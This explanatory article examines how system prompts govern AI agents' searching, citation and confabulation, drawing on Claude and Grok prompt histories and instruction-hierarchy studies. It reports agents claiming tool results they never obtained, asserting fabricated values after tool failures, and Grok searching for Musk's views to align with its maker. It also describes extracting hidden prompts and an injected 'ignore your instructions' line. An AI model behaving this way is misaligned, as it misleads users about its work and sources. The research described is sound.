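# How system prompts affect whether AI agents search, cite sources or make things up

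## What is a system prompt, and what can it govern in an agent that searches?

A system prompt is text that a company or developer places before a conversation with a language model, which has been trained by its maker to treat that text as standing instructions. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, piece by piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots built on such models. Users usually don't see the system prompt. It may set a tone, give today's date, rule out certain topics, describe the available tools and specify when to use them. In 2025 a user got Claude to reveal its system prompt, and the writer Drew Breunig counted 16,739 words in it, nearly 80% of them about tools. OpenAI's prompt for its o4-mini model in ChatGPT was 2,218 words long.

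An agent is a model that can call tools, often several times, before it answers. Many of these tools look things up. Parametric memory is what a model can state from training alone. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it stops at a cutoff date. Retrieval means fetching text from the web or a document store and placing it before the model. A model with no retrieval works closed-book. An agent with a search tool faces a search decision at every turn, which is whether to call the tool or answer without it.

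### What the model receives in one turn

A model's only input when it starts a reply is one long sequence of text. The template in *Define tools*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives the order of the opening part: a sentence announcing that tools are available, rules for formatting a tool call, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt and some tool configuration. The conversation follows, including anything that tools have already returned. Each tool definition includes a prose description of what the tool does and when to use it, and Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". So some of the text that guides an agent's searching is in the tool definitions rather than the developer's system prompt.

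The model cannot run a search itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request, code outside the model runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then continues. This can repeat many times before the final answer. The system prompt, the tools and the code that runs them make up the harness, which is the software around the model.

Each message in the sequence carries a label for its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the label determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict. System messages, which only OpenAI can add, outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool outputs have no authority of their own, so if a web page contains the words "ignore your instructions", the model should treat them as content and not obey them. Companies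 use different terms for these messages. In an earlier edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2024) notes that the developer label was "formerly 'system'", and Anthropic still uses "system prompt" for the text a developer supplies. Below, "system prompt" means the standing text, whoever wrote it, and "developer message" means an instruction from someone building on a model through its programming interface.

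Models learn this ranking through training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people or graders prefer. A system prompt cannot check whether the reply follows it. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not fully match its written rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons: training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation, and a model may apply what it learned to new cases in unintended ways. Training can also replace instructions in a prompt. Breunig noticed that several instructions against well-known blunders had disappeared between the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that Claude 4 still got the letter-counting question right without one. He inferred that Anthropic had moved the fixes into post-training.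 If so, a missing instruction is weak evidence about how the model behaves.

Developers can enforce limits in code that a system prompt can only request. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a developer can use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less readily, but separate settings cap the number of searches and restrict them to listed sites. Once Claude reaches the cap, any further search returns an error, whatever the prompt says. Developers can also forbid tool calls outright, but they cannot always force them. Anthropic notes that several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, do not accept the setting that forces a call. On those models, a developer who wants more searches has to ask for them in the prompt or run them separately and paste in the results, which Anthropic also supports.

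### One question, five steps

Suppose a user asks, "What did the central bank decide about interest rates on Thursday?", and the meeting took place after the model's training ended. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits the handling of such a question into deciding whether to search, writing queries and writing a response. The study combines chat histories donated by 613 users with controlled runs through the companies' programming interfaces. The last stage is worth dividing further, into reading the results, writing the answer and attaching citations, because different instructions apply to each.

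An agent must first decide whether to search. A system prompt might tell it to "search for anything that may have changed since your training". Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* suggests a milder instruction, "Use the tools to investigate before responding", for developers who find that Claude calls tools too rarely. An agent that fails to search when it should might present an interest rate from its training data as current. Models start with very different tendencies to search. On the same 1,000 prompts, Amani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

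Next the agent turns the question into a query. A system prompt can ask for dates in the query, or for several queries from different angles. Without a date, "central bank interest rate decision" may well bring back last quarter's meeting, leaving the agent to work from the wrong page. In the donated histories, nearly 80% of user messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. So the agents dropped much of the user's wording, though they did add exact dates, places and names over successive rounds.

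The search then returns results, each with a web address, a title and some page content. The system prompt might tell the agent to favour official sources, or to trust retrieved text over memory. Such instructions can affect source reliance, which is how far an answer's content follows memory, the user's statements or the retrieved documents. Suppose the user had added "I heard they cut rates". The agent would then have an old figure from training, a rumour from the user and the bank's own statement, and it might repeat the rumour even though it has retrieved the statement. It may also follow a retrieved page that is wrong.

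A system prompt might include instructions to state only what the search results support and to admit when they don't contain the answer. Declining to answer, or reporting that the answer is unknown or that the search did not find it, is called abstention. The concern is that the agent will add a detail that no retrieved page gave, such as how a committee voted. When Amani and colleagues broke responses into single claims, upwards of 15 to 20% matched neither a cited page nor any other page in the search results. In ChatGPT's responses, these claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A claim without a source may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training.

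Finally, a system prompt can govern citations. A typical instruction asks for a source after every factual sentence. The model fails at this step if a link leads nowhere or to a page about something else. Citation support measures whether the cited source exists and states what the sentence attributes to it. How much the prompt matters depends on the harness. Anthropic's search tool always attaches citations, each with the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. When a model writes its references as ordinary prose, no tool supplies these details.

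### Four failures

Four of the things that go wrong along this path matter most to a reader, and each takes different evidence to detect.

| Failure | What happens | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory when a search was needed | The agent calls no search tool and states something that memory could not settle | The log of tool calls, plus a judgement that the question needed a search |
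| Inventing a reference | The agent cites a work or page that does not exist (a fabricated reference) | An attempt to find the work or open the page |
| Citing a real source that does not support the claim | The page exists but does not state what the sentence attributes to it | Reading the page beside the sentence |
| Claiming to have looked when nothing was looked up | The agent reports a search or a tool result although no tool ran | Comparing the answer with the log |

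Whether a question needed a search is the hardest judgement in the table, because models can often answer from memory. In the controlled runs of Amani and colleagues, all four models scored higher on the prompts they chose to answer without searching than on those where they searched, so a low search rate is not a fault in itself.

A web page that no longer exists returns the same error as one that never did, so an error alone doesn't show that an agent invented the address. When a server reported that a page did not exist, the study's researchers therefore looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They classified the link as dead if they found a copy and as hallucinated if they didn't. By that test, 1 to 2% of cited addresses were hallucinated, which the researchers call a conservative lower bound. Single cases remain uncertain because no archive holds everything.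 The figure applies to agents with a search tool, not to models citing from memory.

An agent can falsely claim to have looked something up for more than one reason. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, has a category for agents that admit they cannot call a tool, "assume" what it would have returned, and then treat the assumption as an observation in their conclusion. A reader could at least notice the admission. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 13 agents working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, and found that they reported tool results without any executed call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the harness, the software running the agent, accepted a final answer written together with a tool request and never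 ran the request. The models are old (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their contemporaries) and the work has a single author, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in use now. The mechanism still matters because no wording in a system prompt would make that software run the request.

### Why models confabulate

Confabulation, which most papers call hallucination, is a fluent, specific statement that the model has no basis for. It follows fairly directly from how developers make these systems. The first stage of training rewards likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation of "The committee voted" is a pair of numbers, even if the model has never come across the vote. Later stages and the tests that developers compete on have often made confabulation worse by giving full marks to a lucky guess and none to an admission of ignorance. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026),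 in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, point out a similar problem in tests of tool use, which mostly grade the final answer, so an agent that invents a value scores the same as one that truthfully reports a broken tool. They also cite earlier findings that models can partly tell what they know and can recognise unanswerable questions, yet don't reliably abstain from answering. At least some confabulation therefore happens when the model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty, which an instruction could tell it to act on.

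### Compliance, effect and accuracy

Compliance means that the output does what the instruction asks. An instruction has an effect if the agent behaves differently with it than without it, so establishing an effect requires a comparison run without the instruction. Accuracy means that the answer is true. One of these often occurs without the others. An agent told to search for news may comply perfectly even though the instruction had no effect, because it would have searched anyway. Another agent, told to search every time, might go from searching on half of all questions to three quarters, which is a large effect but poor compliance.

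An agent can obey an instruction in its system prompt without its answer becoming any more accurate. In a case from Sethi and colleagues, a user asks for the balance of a bank account, and the tool reports success but returns a corrupted value, "#Zx!!". The agent follows the system prompt's instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and replies that the current balance is #Zx!!.

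The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 such requests, each with an unusable tool result. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value that the result could not support, or declined with a false excuse. The share of dishonest responses was 14.10% with the instruction and 10.17% without it. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this is not good evidence that the instruction did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

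Searching more does not guarantee accuracy either. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search and ran them again with search switched off. GPT-5.3-chat clearly benefited from search, scoring 3.50 out of 5 for factuality with it and 2.81 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched nearly six times as often, scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without, though its answers were somewhat more complete with search. Claude's small drop deserves little weight because another model did the grading, and on a sample of 30 responses its factuality score fell within one point of the human median only 67% of the time. Still, searching on 825 prompts brought no measured gain in Claude's factuality, so an instruction that only made it search more would not obviously make it more truthful.

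## What do deployed system prompts say about searching, citing and not knowing?

Anthropic revised Claude's instructions through 2025 and into 2026 to encourage more searching. Most of the evidence comes from text that outsiders got Claude to print, because Anthropic publishes only part of what the model receives.

### Published text and extracted text

Anthropic posts the core system prompts for Claude's website and mobile app, and the programmer Simon Willison tracks how they change. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompt for a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, with its predecessor's. Anthropic had removed every mention of a tool for ending abusive conversations, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it still described detailed rules for using it. According to the model, the core prompt is followed by further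 blocks, including web search and citation guidelines, depending on which features are on.

That is a model's account of its own input, and models make things up about themselves too. But it fits a leaked copy of an earlier prompt, which Willison (2025) went through in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The leaked copy began with the text Anthropic had published and continued with long tool instructions that Anthropic had left out.

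Five days after Willison's post, Breunig (2026) compared an extracted copy of the newer Fable 5.1 prompt with its predecessor in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*. The prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 5 mentions a Fable 5.2, so it is probably newer still. It lists web search among the settings that a user can turn on or off. The published prompts also include some instructions about searching. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the Opus 5 prompt about a temporary suspension of two Claude models, with instructions for Claude to look for newer information on the matter when it can search and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's site.

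All of this applies to Anthropic's own apps, and Anthropic states that updates to these prompts do not apply to its API. Amani and colleagues made their controlled runs through APIs, so the app's prompt can't be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched so often in their study.

Other companies publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, regularly released the full prompts for its chatbot Grok, while OpenAI, Google and Meta released none for their most advanced systems. In April 2026 Willison nonetheless called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. He had reason to distrust xAI's public collection, as the Grok cases below show.

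To extract a prompt, someone usually just asks the model to print its instructions. The model may refuse, leave parts out or make something up. A few checks help:

- **Repetition.** Willison tried several approaches on ChatGPT's study mode and got the same text each time, which convinced him that it was real.
- **Behaviour.** He also suspected that GPT-5 received a hidden prompt even through OpenAI's programming interface, so he asked it for the date. It answered correctly, and did so again when he supplied a system prompt of his own.
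- **Comparison.** Where a company has published part of a prompt, that part of the extracted copy should match.

An extracted prompt can look genuine but belong to a different model. When a user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found ordinary Grok 4's prompt. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) says that extraction has become increasingly hard and that the results should be treated with caution.

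Secondhand reports introduce errors of their own. Willison and the marketing site PPC Land (2025) described the leaked Claude 4 prompt. Willison lists "current events" among the topics on which Claude should never search, while PPC Land reports that they trigger an immediate search. Either one report is wrong or the leaked text contradicts itself. It makes sense to trust wording that appears in more than one extraction and to give little weight to a line that only one site quotes.

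### Rules that sort questions

Willison counted 6,471 tokens of search instructions in the May 2025 leak (a token is a word or a piece of one). The instructions sort questions into four categories, and PPC Land gives the wording for each. If the answer rarely changes and Claude knows it well, Claude never searches. If Claude has a solid answer but newer information might help, as with population figures, it answers first and then offers to search. For a simple question about something that changes daily, weekly or monthly, Claude immediately searches once. Anything that needs comparison or synthesis counts as research and gets 2 to 20 tool calls. Words such as "deep dive", "analyze" and "comprehensive" in the user's request raise the minimum to five calls.

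Claude reads the categories as part of its input and judges which one a question belongs to, with no separate program doing the sorting. A question about what the central bank decided on Thursday should get one search. Asking what the US Federal Reserve will do next should lead to about five searches and a fetch of one full page, because the leaked text uses almost exactly that question as an example of research.

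The sorting depends on how quickly the answer changes and how well Claude knows it. The second judgement is riskier because the model has to assess its own knowledge, and a model that is confidently wrong will put the question in the "never search" category.

*Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* (2025), an extracted prompt from November 2025, relies more on the first judgement. It says Claude should answer a question about the Pythagorean theorem without searching but must search for the current president of Harvard. Universities seldom change presidents, but Claude cannot know from training who holds the post now. The number of tool calls still rises with difficulty, with one for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. If a task needs more than 20 calls, Claude should suggest a separate Research feature.

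According to the same text, Claude should keep queries to between one and six words and include a date where one matters. Search results give only short extracts, so Claude should fetch the complete page when it needs more. It should favour original sources such as company blogs, peer-reviewed papers and government sites, and search again if results conflict. It should generally believe even surprising results, such as the unexpected death of a public figure. The exceptions are topics that attract conspiracy theories and those where sites compete for search rankings, such as product recommendations.

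These rules sometimes conflict. One passage requires a search on slower-changing matters such as laws and policies, but a reminder near the end forbids searching on "topics with a slow rate of change". In a worked example about the US retirement age, Claude searches, so the first rule seems to be intended, but a model has to infer that.

### Citations by sentence number

The November 2025 text also has Claude mark its sources by wrapping each claim from the search results in a pair of tags. The opening tag contains document and sentence numbers. The index 0-2 points to sentence 2 of document 0, and 0-2:4 covers sentences 2 to 4. If a claim rests on several separate passages, Claude lists them all, separated by commas. It should cite the fewest sentences that support the claim. Users don't see the numbers, so the software around the model presumably converts them into links.

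With this format Claude doesn't have to write a web address or title from memory, which removes one way of inventing a reference. It can still cite a sentence that doesn't support the claim. The rule also covers only claims drawn from search results, so a statement based on what Claude learned in training can appear without a tag in the same paragraph, and a reader may not notice the difference.

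The text gives Claude contradictory instructions on quotation. Its citation rules forbid quoting even short phrases from a source, because citation tags are for attribution, not permission to copy. A later section on copyright allows one quotation of under 15 words per source. The text then gives an example of a correct answer in which Claude puts quoted words inside citation tags.

The instruction against fabricated references is also in that copyright section, not among the citation rules. In May 2025 the wording was "Do not hallucinate false sources", and Claude was to leave out any source it was unsure of. By November this had become "NEVER invent attributions", and if Claude wasn't confident about the source for a statement, the instruction was "simply do not include it". "It" could mean the source or the statement. If it means the source, as in the earlier version, Claude may keep a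 claim it can't source and give no citation.

### What Claude should do when it doesn't know

The *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* tells Claude that if search results contain nothing relevant, it should politely tell the user that the answer isn't there and cite nothing. It also tells Claude to give every question a substantive response and not to mention its knowledge cutoff or lack of live data, because doing so is "unnecessary and annoying". Claude may therefore report that a search failed, but it should rarely say that its memory is out of date. That restriction assumes that Claude searches whenever its memory might be stale. If it doesn't search, the user gets an old answer without a warning.

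The prompts Anthropic published for two models in September and October 2025 handle current events differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 should give its latest information, warn that things may have changed and point the user to the web search setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 should search without asking permission and take particular care over events that either happened or didn't, such as deaths and elections. It should also avoid overconfident claims about what the results, or a lack of results, prove.

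*Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an annotated comparison of extracted prompts, includes a later rule about tools that Claude has to look up before it can use them. Claude may say that a capability or piece of context is unavailable only after it has searched for a suitable tool and found none. The rule targets false claims that Claude lacks access to something and doesn't address invented facts.

### From offering to search to searching first

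| Model | Date | Status of the text | Rule on searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Early 2025 | Extracted | Answer from knowledge first; if a search might help, offer one |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | Extracted | Search immediately on time-sensitive topics; in unclear cases, answer and offer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Published | Search for current news without asking |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Extracted | When in doubt, search |
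| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Extracted | Search before every factual question about the present-day world |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Extracted | The same, and don't offer to look up what the user has already asked for |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Extracted | The "search first" block is absent |

Breunig noticed the first change. Claude 3.7 had been told to "simply OFFER to search instead" when a search might help but wasn't obviously needed. He suggested that Anthropic made the change because it had grown more confident in its search tool or had seen users turning to Claude for searches. He guessed that the second reason mattered more.

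The April 2026 version goes much further, adding a block headed "search first" at the top of the rules on Claude's behaviour. According to this block, present-day facts such as prices, laws and office-holders cannot come from training data, and "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search". Claude therefore only has to recognise that a question concerns the present, and no longer has to make the second of the two judgements, which is how well it knows the answer.

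*Claude Opus 4.7* compares Opus 4.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the differences could be between model lines rather than between March and April. A new tool doesn't seem to explain the change. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, listed the tools Claude named, including web search and page fetching, and believed the list hadn't changed since Opus 4.6.

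Then the block apparently disappeared. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* compares two extracted prompts, and "search first" appears in only one, which seems to be Opus 4.8's. A separate extraction from June 2026, *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), also opens without the block, though it is labelled unverified. Claude Fable 5 still had to search Anthropic's documentation before answering questions about the company's products. Anthropic may have trained the habit into the newer model, moved the rule to a different part of the prompt, or decided that Claude was searching too much. We can't tell which from the text. Controlled comparisons are needed to measure how much such wording changes an agent's search rate.

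### ChatGPT, Grok and a template for developers

OpenAI publishes no counterpart to Claude's core prompt, so any comparison depends on extracted fragments. The fragments that Willison and AI World discuss cover the date, answer length, shopping and saving memories, but don't show how OpenAI words its rules for search and citation. The date matters because a model that doesn't know it has little basis for judging how old its knowledge is. In its July 2026 comparison, AI World counted about 25,000 words in the latest Claude prompt. GPT-5.6's prompt was slightly shorter than its predecessor's, and Grok's was minimal.

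Grok's prompts contain rules about sources that have no equivalent in Claude's. In July 2025, one published line told Grok to handle current events and subjective claims by "finding diverse sources representing all parties". The line also told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and that it didn't need to repeat this to the user. Grok was therefore supposed to discount these viewpoints in advance, and could do so without telling the user.

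Prompts for document search are much shorter. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells AI Search, a service that answers questions from a developer's own files. Cloudflare's *System prompt* gives sample instructions for two stages. Cloudflare applies a default prompt when a developer supplies none, but doesn't say that the samples are that default.

The first sample has a model rewrite the user's question as search terms. It turns a question about fixing a flat bike tire into 13 words, including "puncture", "patch" and "inner tube". Claude's queries have a limit of about six words, but they go to a web search engine. Cloudflare's sample is for a vector database, which matches passages by meaning, so synonyms may help.

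The second sample prompt covers how the model answers once the service has retrieved the documents, so the model doesn't decide whether to search. It should say which documents it used, point out contradictions between them and explain why it preferred one answer. If the documents don't contain enough information, it should say so explicitly and still answer from what is available. It should also leave out anything not directly relevant and avoid sending the user to the files. Citing a whole document is far less precise than citing a numbered sentence, and the citation takes more work to check. Cloudflare's logs record the exact prompt behind each call, which gives developers one advantage over people studying Claude.

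### Grok's sources

The clearest public cases of system prompts affecting where answers come from involve Grok. In February 2025 its prompt contained an instruction to ignore certain sources. In a post that appears to concern this episode, Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that xAI left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asked Grok to do. Willison reproduces the post without a date, and Babuschkin or xAI later deleted it.

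Under an instruction of this kind, Grok can run a good query, receive relevant pages and then drop the ones the prompt excludes. Every citation in the answer could be accurate, and a reader who checked them all wouldn't learn that relevant pages had been left out.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a "white genocide" narrative. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI essentially confirmed that someone had again changed the prompt, this time to make Grok take the narrative seriously. Grok also produced a purported copy of the altered prompt, but Platformer warned readers not to trust it.

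Early that July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison first suspected the published line about biased media and another that permitted politically incorrect claims. In its own review, xAI blamed different wording, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That wording didn't appear in the prompt history xAI had published, so a company's published prompt may not be the one its product is running.

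xAI released Grok 4 that same month, and users found that it sometimes searched the social network X for Musk's posts when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. One query looked for anything Musk had written about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. By 15 July xAI had explained that, when asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but was made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company.

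xAI's account involves no instruction to consult Musk. If it is right, the behavior came from the model's own name and maker, which the prompt may have stated as facts. Nobody reading the prompt for rules about sources would have predicted this behavior.

xAI added a line requiring Grok's responses to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It made a second change for questions about Grok itself. When users asked for its surname, Grok had no answer, searched the web and came back with the MechaHitler meme. The new instruction told it that third-party sources on such questions "cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked". Anthropic was telling Claude to search more during the same year, but for this kind of question the web was a worse source than whatever Grok already had.

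The rule about Musk's opinions has survived in some form. In May 2026 the Greek news site in.gr reported on a *Washington Post* investigation into extracted prompts. Its article *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* quotes a version of the rule for politically contested questions that don't need a search. If a user asks for Grok's personal opinion on one, Grok must not search, and must not rely on the views of Musk or xAI or on its own earlier answers. This is stricter than the July 2025 line because it forbids the search itself. Perhaps the first wording didn't work well enough, or perhaps xAI was being careful. xAI's July 2025 statement gave no measurements from before and after the change.

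### Why companies use prompts, and what a rule proves

Changing a prompt is quick and cheap. in.gr describes it as a way to adjust a chatbot without another long and expensive round of training, and xAI's response to the Musk searches took days. Platformer cites two computer scientists who told the news site 404 Media that someone would edit the prompt to change a bot's output extremely quickly, with no regard for the rest of the system. A rule written for one kind of question is also part of the input for every other kind.

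Companies also write rules for reasons other than correcting the model's mistakes. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) lists legal obligations and product goals alongside safety. The long section on song lyrics in Fable 5.1's prompt appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Anthropic may have added the section even if Claude was reproducing no more lyrics than before.

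Willison had earlier suggested reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. That is a reasonable first guess, but a rule doesn't show how often the model did what it forbids. xAI's rule about surnames followed a single viral meme. Breunig found a new ban on opening with flattery in the Claude 4 prompt and traced it to a flaw in a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, about a month earlier. He thought the flaw had come to light too late for Anthropic to fix the habit through training. "NEVER invent attributions" may therefore be a response to thousands of fabricated references, a few embarrassing ones, or none.

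A rule may also fail to work. The November 2025 Claude prompt states its quotation limit several times, much of it in capitals, which suggests that its writers weren't sure the model would obey. Claude 3.7's prompt had included a hint for handling altered versions of classic riddles, which Anthropic dropped for Claude 4. When Willison found that Claude Sonnet 4 got such a riddle wrong, he put the hint back in through his own system prompt. The model still couldn't solve the riddle without a good deal of extra prodding, though one riddle is thin evidence.

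## How reliably do models follow system prompts in general?

Models usually follow a single clear rule in a system prompt when nothing competes with it. They become much less reliable when the user asks for something different, when the prompt contains dozens of rules, or when a conversation or task runs long. Most measurements cover rules about format, such as answering in French or including a given word, because a program can check them.

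### How models learn the ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers compared language models to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine, because a model could give a stranger's text as much weight as the developer's instructions. They proposed that models should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes how the OpenAI team trained a model on two kinds of examples. When a lower-priority request was compatible with the higher-priority instruction, the model learned to follow both. When the request opposed that instruction or set an unrelated task, the model learned to ignore the request. Training needs both kinds because a model trained only on conflicts could do well by always ignoring users.

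The 2026 paper builds its own training examples from pairs of text-processing instructions. For example, the system prompt might ask for a sentence in capitals while the user asks for its words in reverse order. A Python program carries out each instruction, and the model is then trained to prefer the answer that obeys the system prompt over the one that obeys the user. Nobody has to judge the answers by hand. The method doesn't extend to instructions like "be honest about what you didn't find", because no short program can produce the right answer.

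Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* why it is hard to train models to rank instructions. A model that breaks a system rule may have ranked the instructions wrongly, or it may just be bad at following that rule. Some conflicts are subtle, and a model can also learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. The team trained GPT-5-Mini on a set of conflicts, generating new adversarial examples during training, and its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In some of those benchmarks people deliberately attack the model, so the average is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary disagreements between a user and a system prompt.

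### What the ranking settles

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each of its own rules one of five levels of authority. A grading prompt in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) defines the same five levels compactly:

| Level of the rule | What can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in the conversation |
| System | A system message |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from the developer |
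| User | An explicit instruction from the developer or the user |
| Guideline | An explicit instruction, or context such as the user's history |

If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to give a source after every factual sentence, and a user asking about the central bank adds "skip the sources". The agent should follow the developer's rule. If the developer had said nothing about sources, the agent should leave them out unless a higher-ranked rule required them. If the user only asks for the answer in French, the instructions don't conflict, and the agent should write in French with sources. Ranking instructions by authority therefore helps only when they conflict, not when the model overlooks a rule or can't carry it out.

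OpenAI places truthfulness at the user level, so only an explicit instruction can override it, while tone is a guideline that can shift with context. Under these written rules, a developer who asks for brisk, confident answers has not given the model permission to guess.

### When the user asks for something else

The simplest test of whether models rank system prompts above user prompts uses two rules that a model could follow separately but not together. *Control Illusion* (2025) used pairs such as a rule requiring the entire response in English and another requiring it in French. The researchers varied how they presented the pairs and checked which rule the output followed. They concluded that separating system and user prompts did not create a reliable hierarchy, even for simple formatting conflicts.

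*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) ran a similar test with 41 conflicts on eight models. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which message a rule was in. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. So a developer can't assume that a model ranks instructions just because its input has a separate slot for system prompts.

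The same study examined Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that usually followed the user over the system prompt when the two conflicted. The researchers could predict which one the model would follow from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Adjusting those activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. At least in this model, then, the system prompt was overridden during processing. The intervention covered only four conflicts, and Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than the models behind current search agents.

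Stronger models have the problem too, though perhaps less severely. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites three evaluations of commercial models that found the boundary between system and user instructions brittle. All three date from 2024 or 2025 and predate the newest models.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 853 harder tasks, in which numbered tags gave instructions up to 12 levels of priority. One instruction might be to indent code with tabs and another to use two spaces, and the model had to follow the one with higher priority. None of the conflicts was presented as an attack. Frontier models such as GPT-5.4 passed about 40% of the tasks, and no model reached 50%.

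That figure probably exaggerates the ranking problem, because a model could rank every rule correctly and still fail for an unrelated reason. To pass a coding task, a model had to write working code and satisfy every winning style rule, about six on average. The other tasks had nearly 13 active rules each. Accuracy also fell when the researchers added more levels of priority but kept the number of winning rules fixed, which is better evidence of a ranking problem. Changing only the notation for priority cut the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

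These conflicts all occurred within a single message, so the models had to apply a ranking they had just read rather than the one between system and user messages that they learned in training. Agents face this situation when a system prompt, a tool description and a project file all give instructions.

### Ten rules at 97% each

Suppose a system prompt contains ten rules that all apply to every answer, and the model follows each one 97% of the time. If the rules are independent, so that breaking one makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten hold is

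0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

About one answer in four breaks at least one rule, even though models seem to follow each rule reliably on its own. The share of answers that follow every rule falls to 30% with 40 rules and 9% with 80.

The failures are probably not independent, because all the rules apply to the same answer. A model that misreads the task may break several rules at once, and a tight word limit makes it harder to include every required phrase. Even so, if a model breaks each of the ten rules in 3% of answers, the share of answers that follow all ten must lie between 70% (if no two failures ever occur in the same answer) and 97% (if the failures always occur together). The 74% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

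A bigger weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the model follows every rule 97% of the time, even as more rules are added. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed single rules. The model always included a title and avoided commas when told to, but it hit a specified character count only 62% of the time. If one of the ten rules is like that, at most 62% of answers can satisfy the whole prompt, however well the model follows the other nine.

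### What happens as rules accumulate

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule, and each percentage below comes from 160 essays.

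| Model | All rules met, 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

These numbers fall faster than they would if the model followed each rule independently at a constant rate. Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules implies about 99.4% compliance per rule if the rules are independent. At that rate it should satisfy all 40 rules in 77% of essays, but it did so in 24%. The gap can't be due to the added rules being harder, since Eliav describes the five fixed rules as the harder ones and every rule added later was about words. Either the model got worse at each rule as the list grew, or the rules made each other harder to follow because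 a short essay has limited room for required words.

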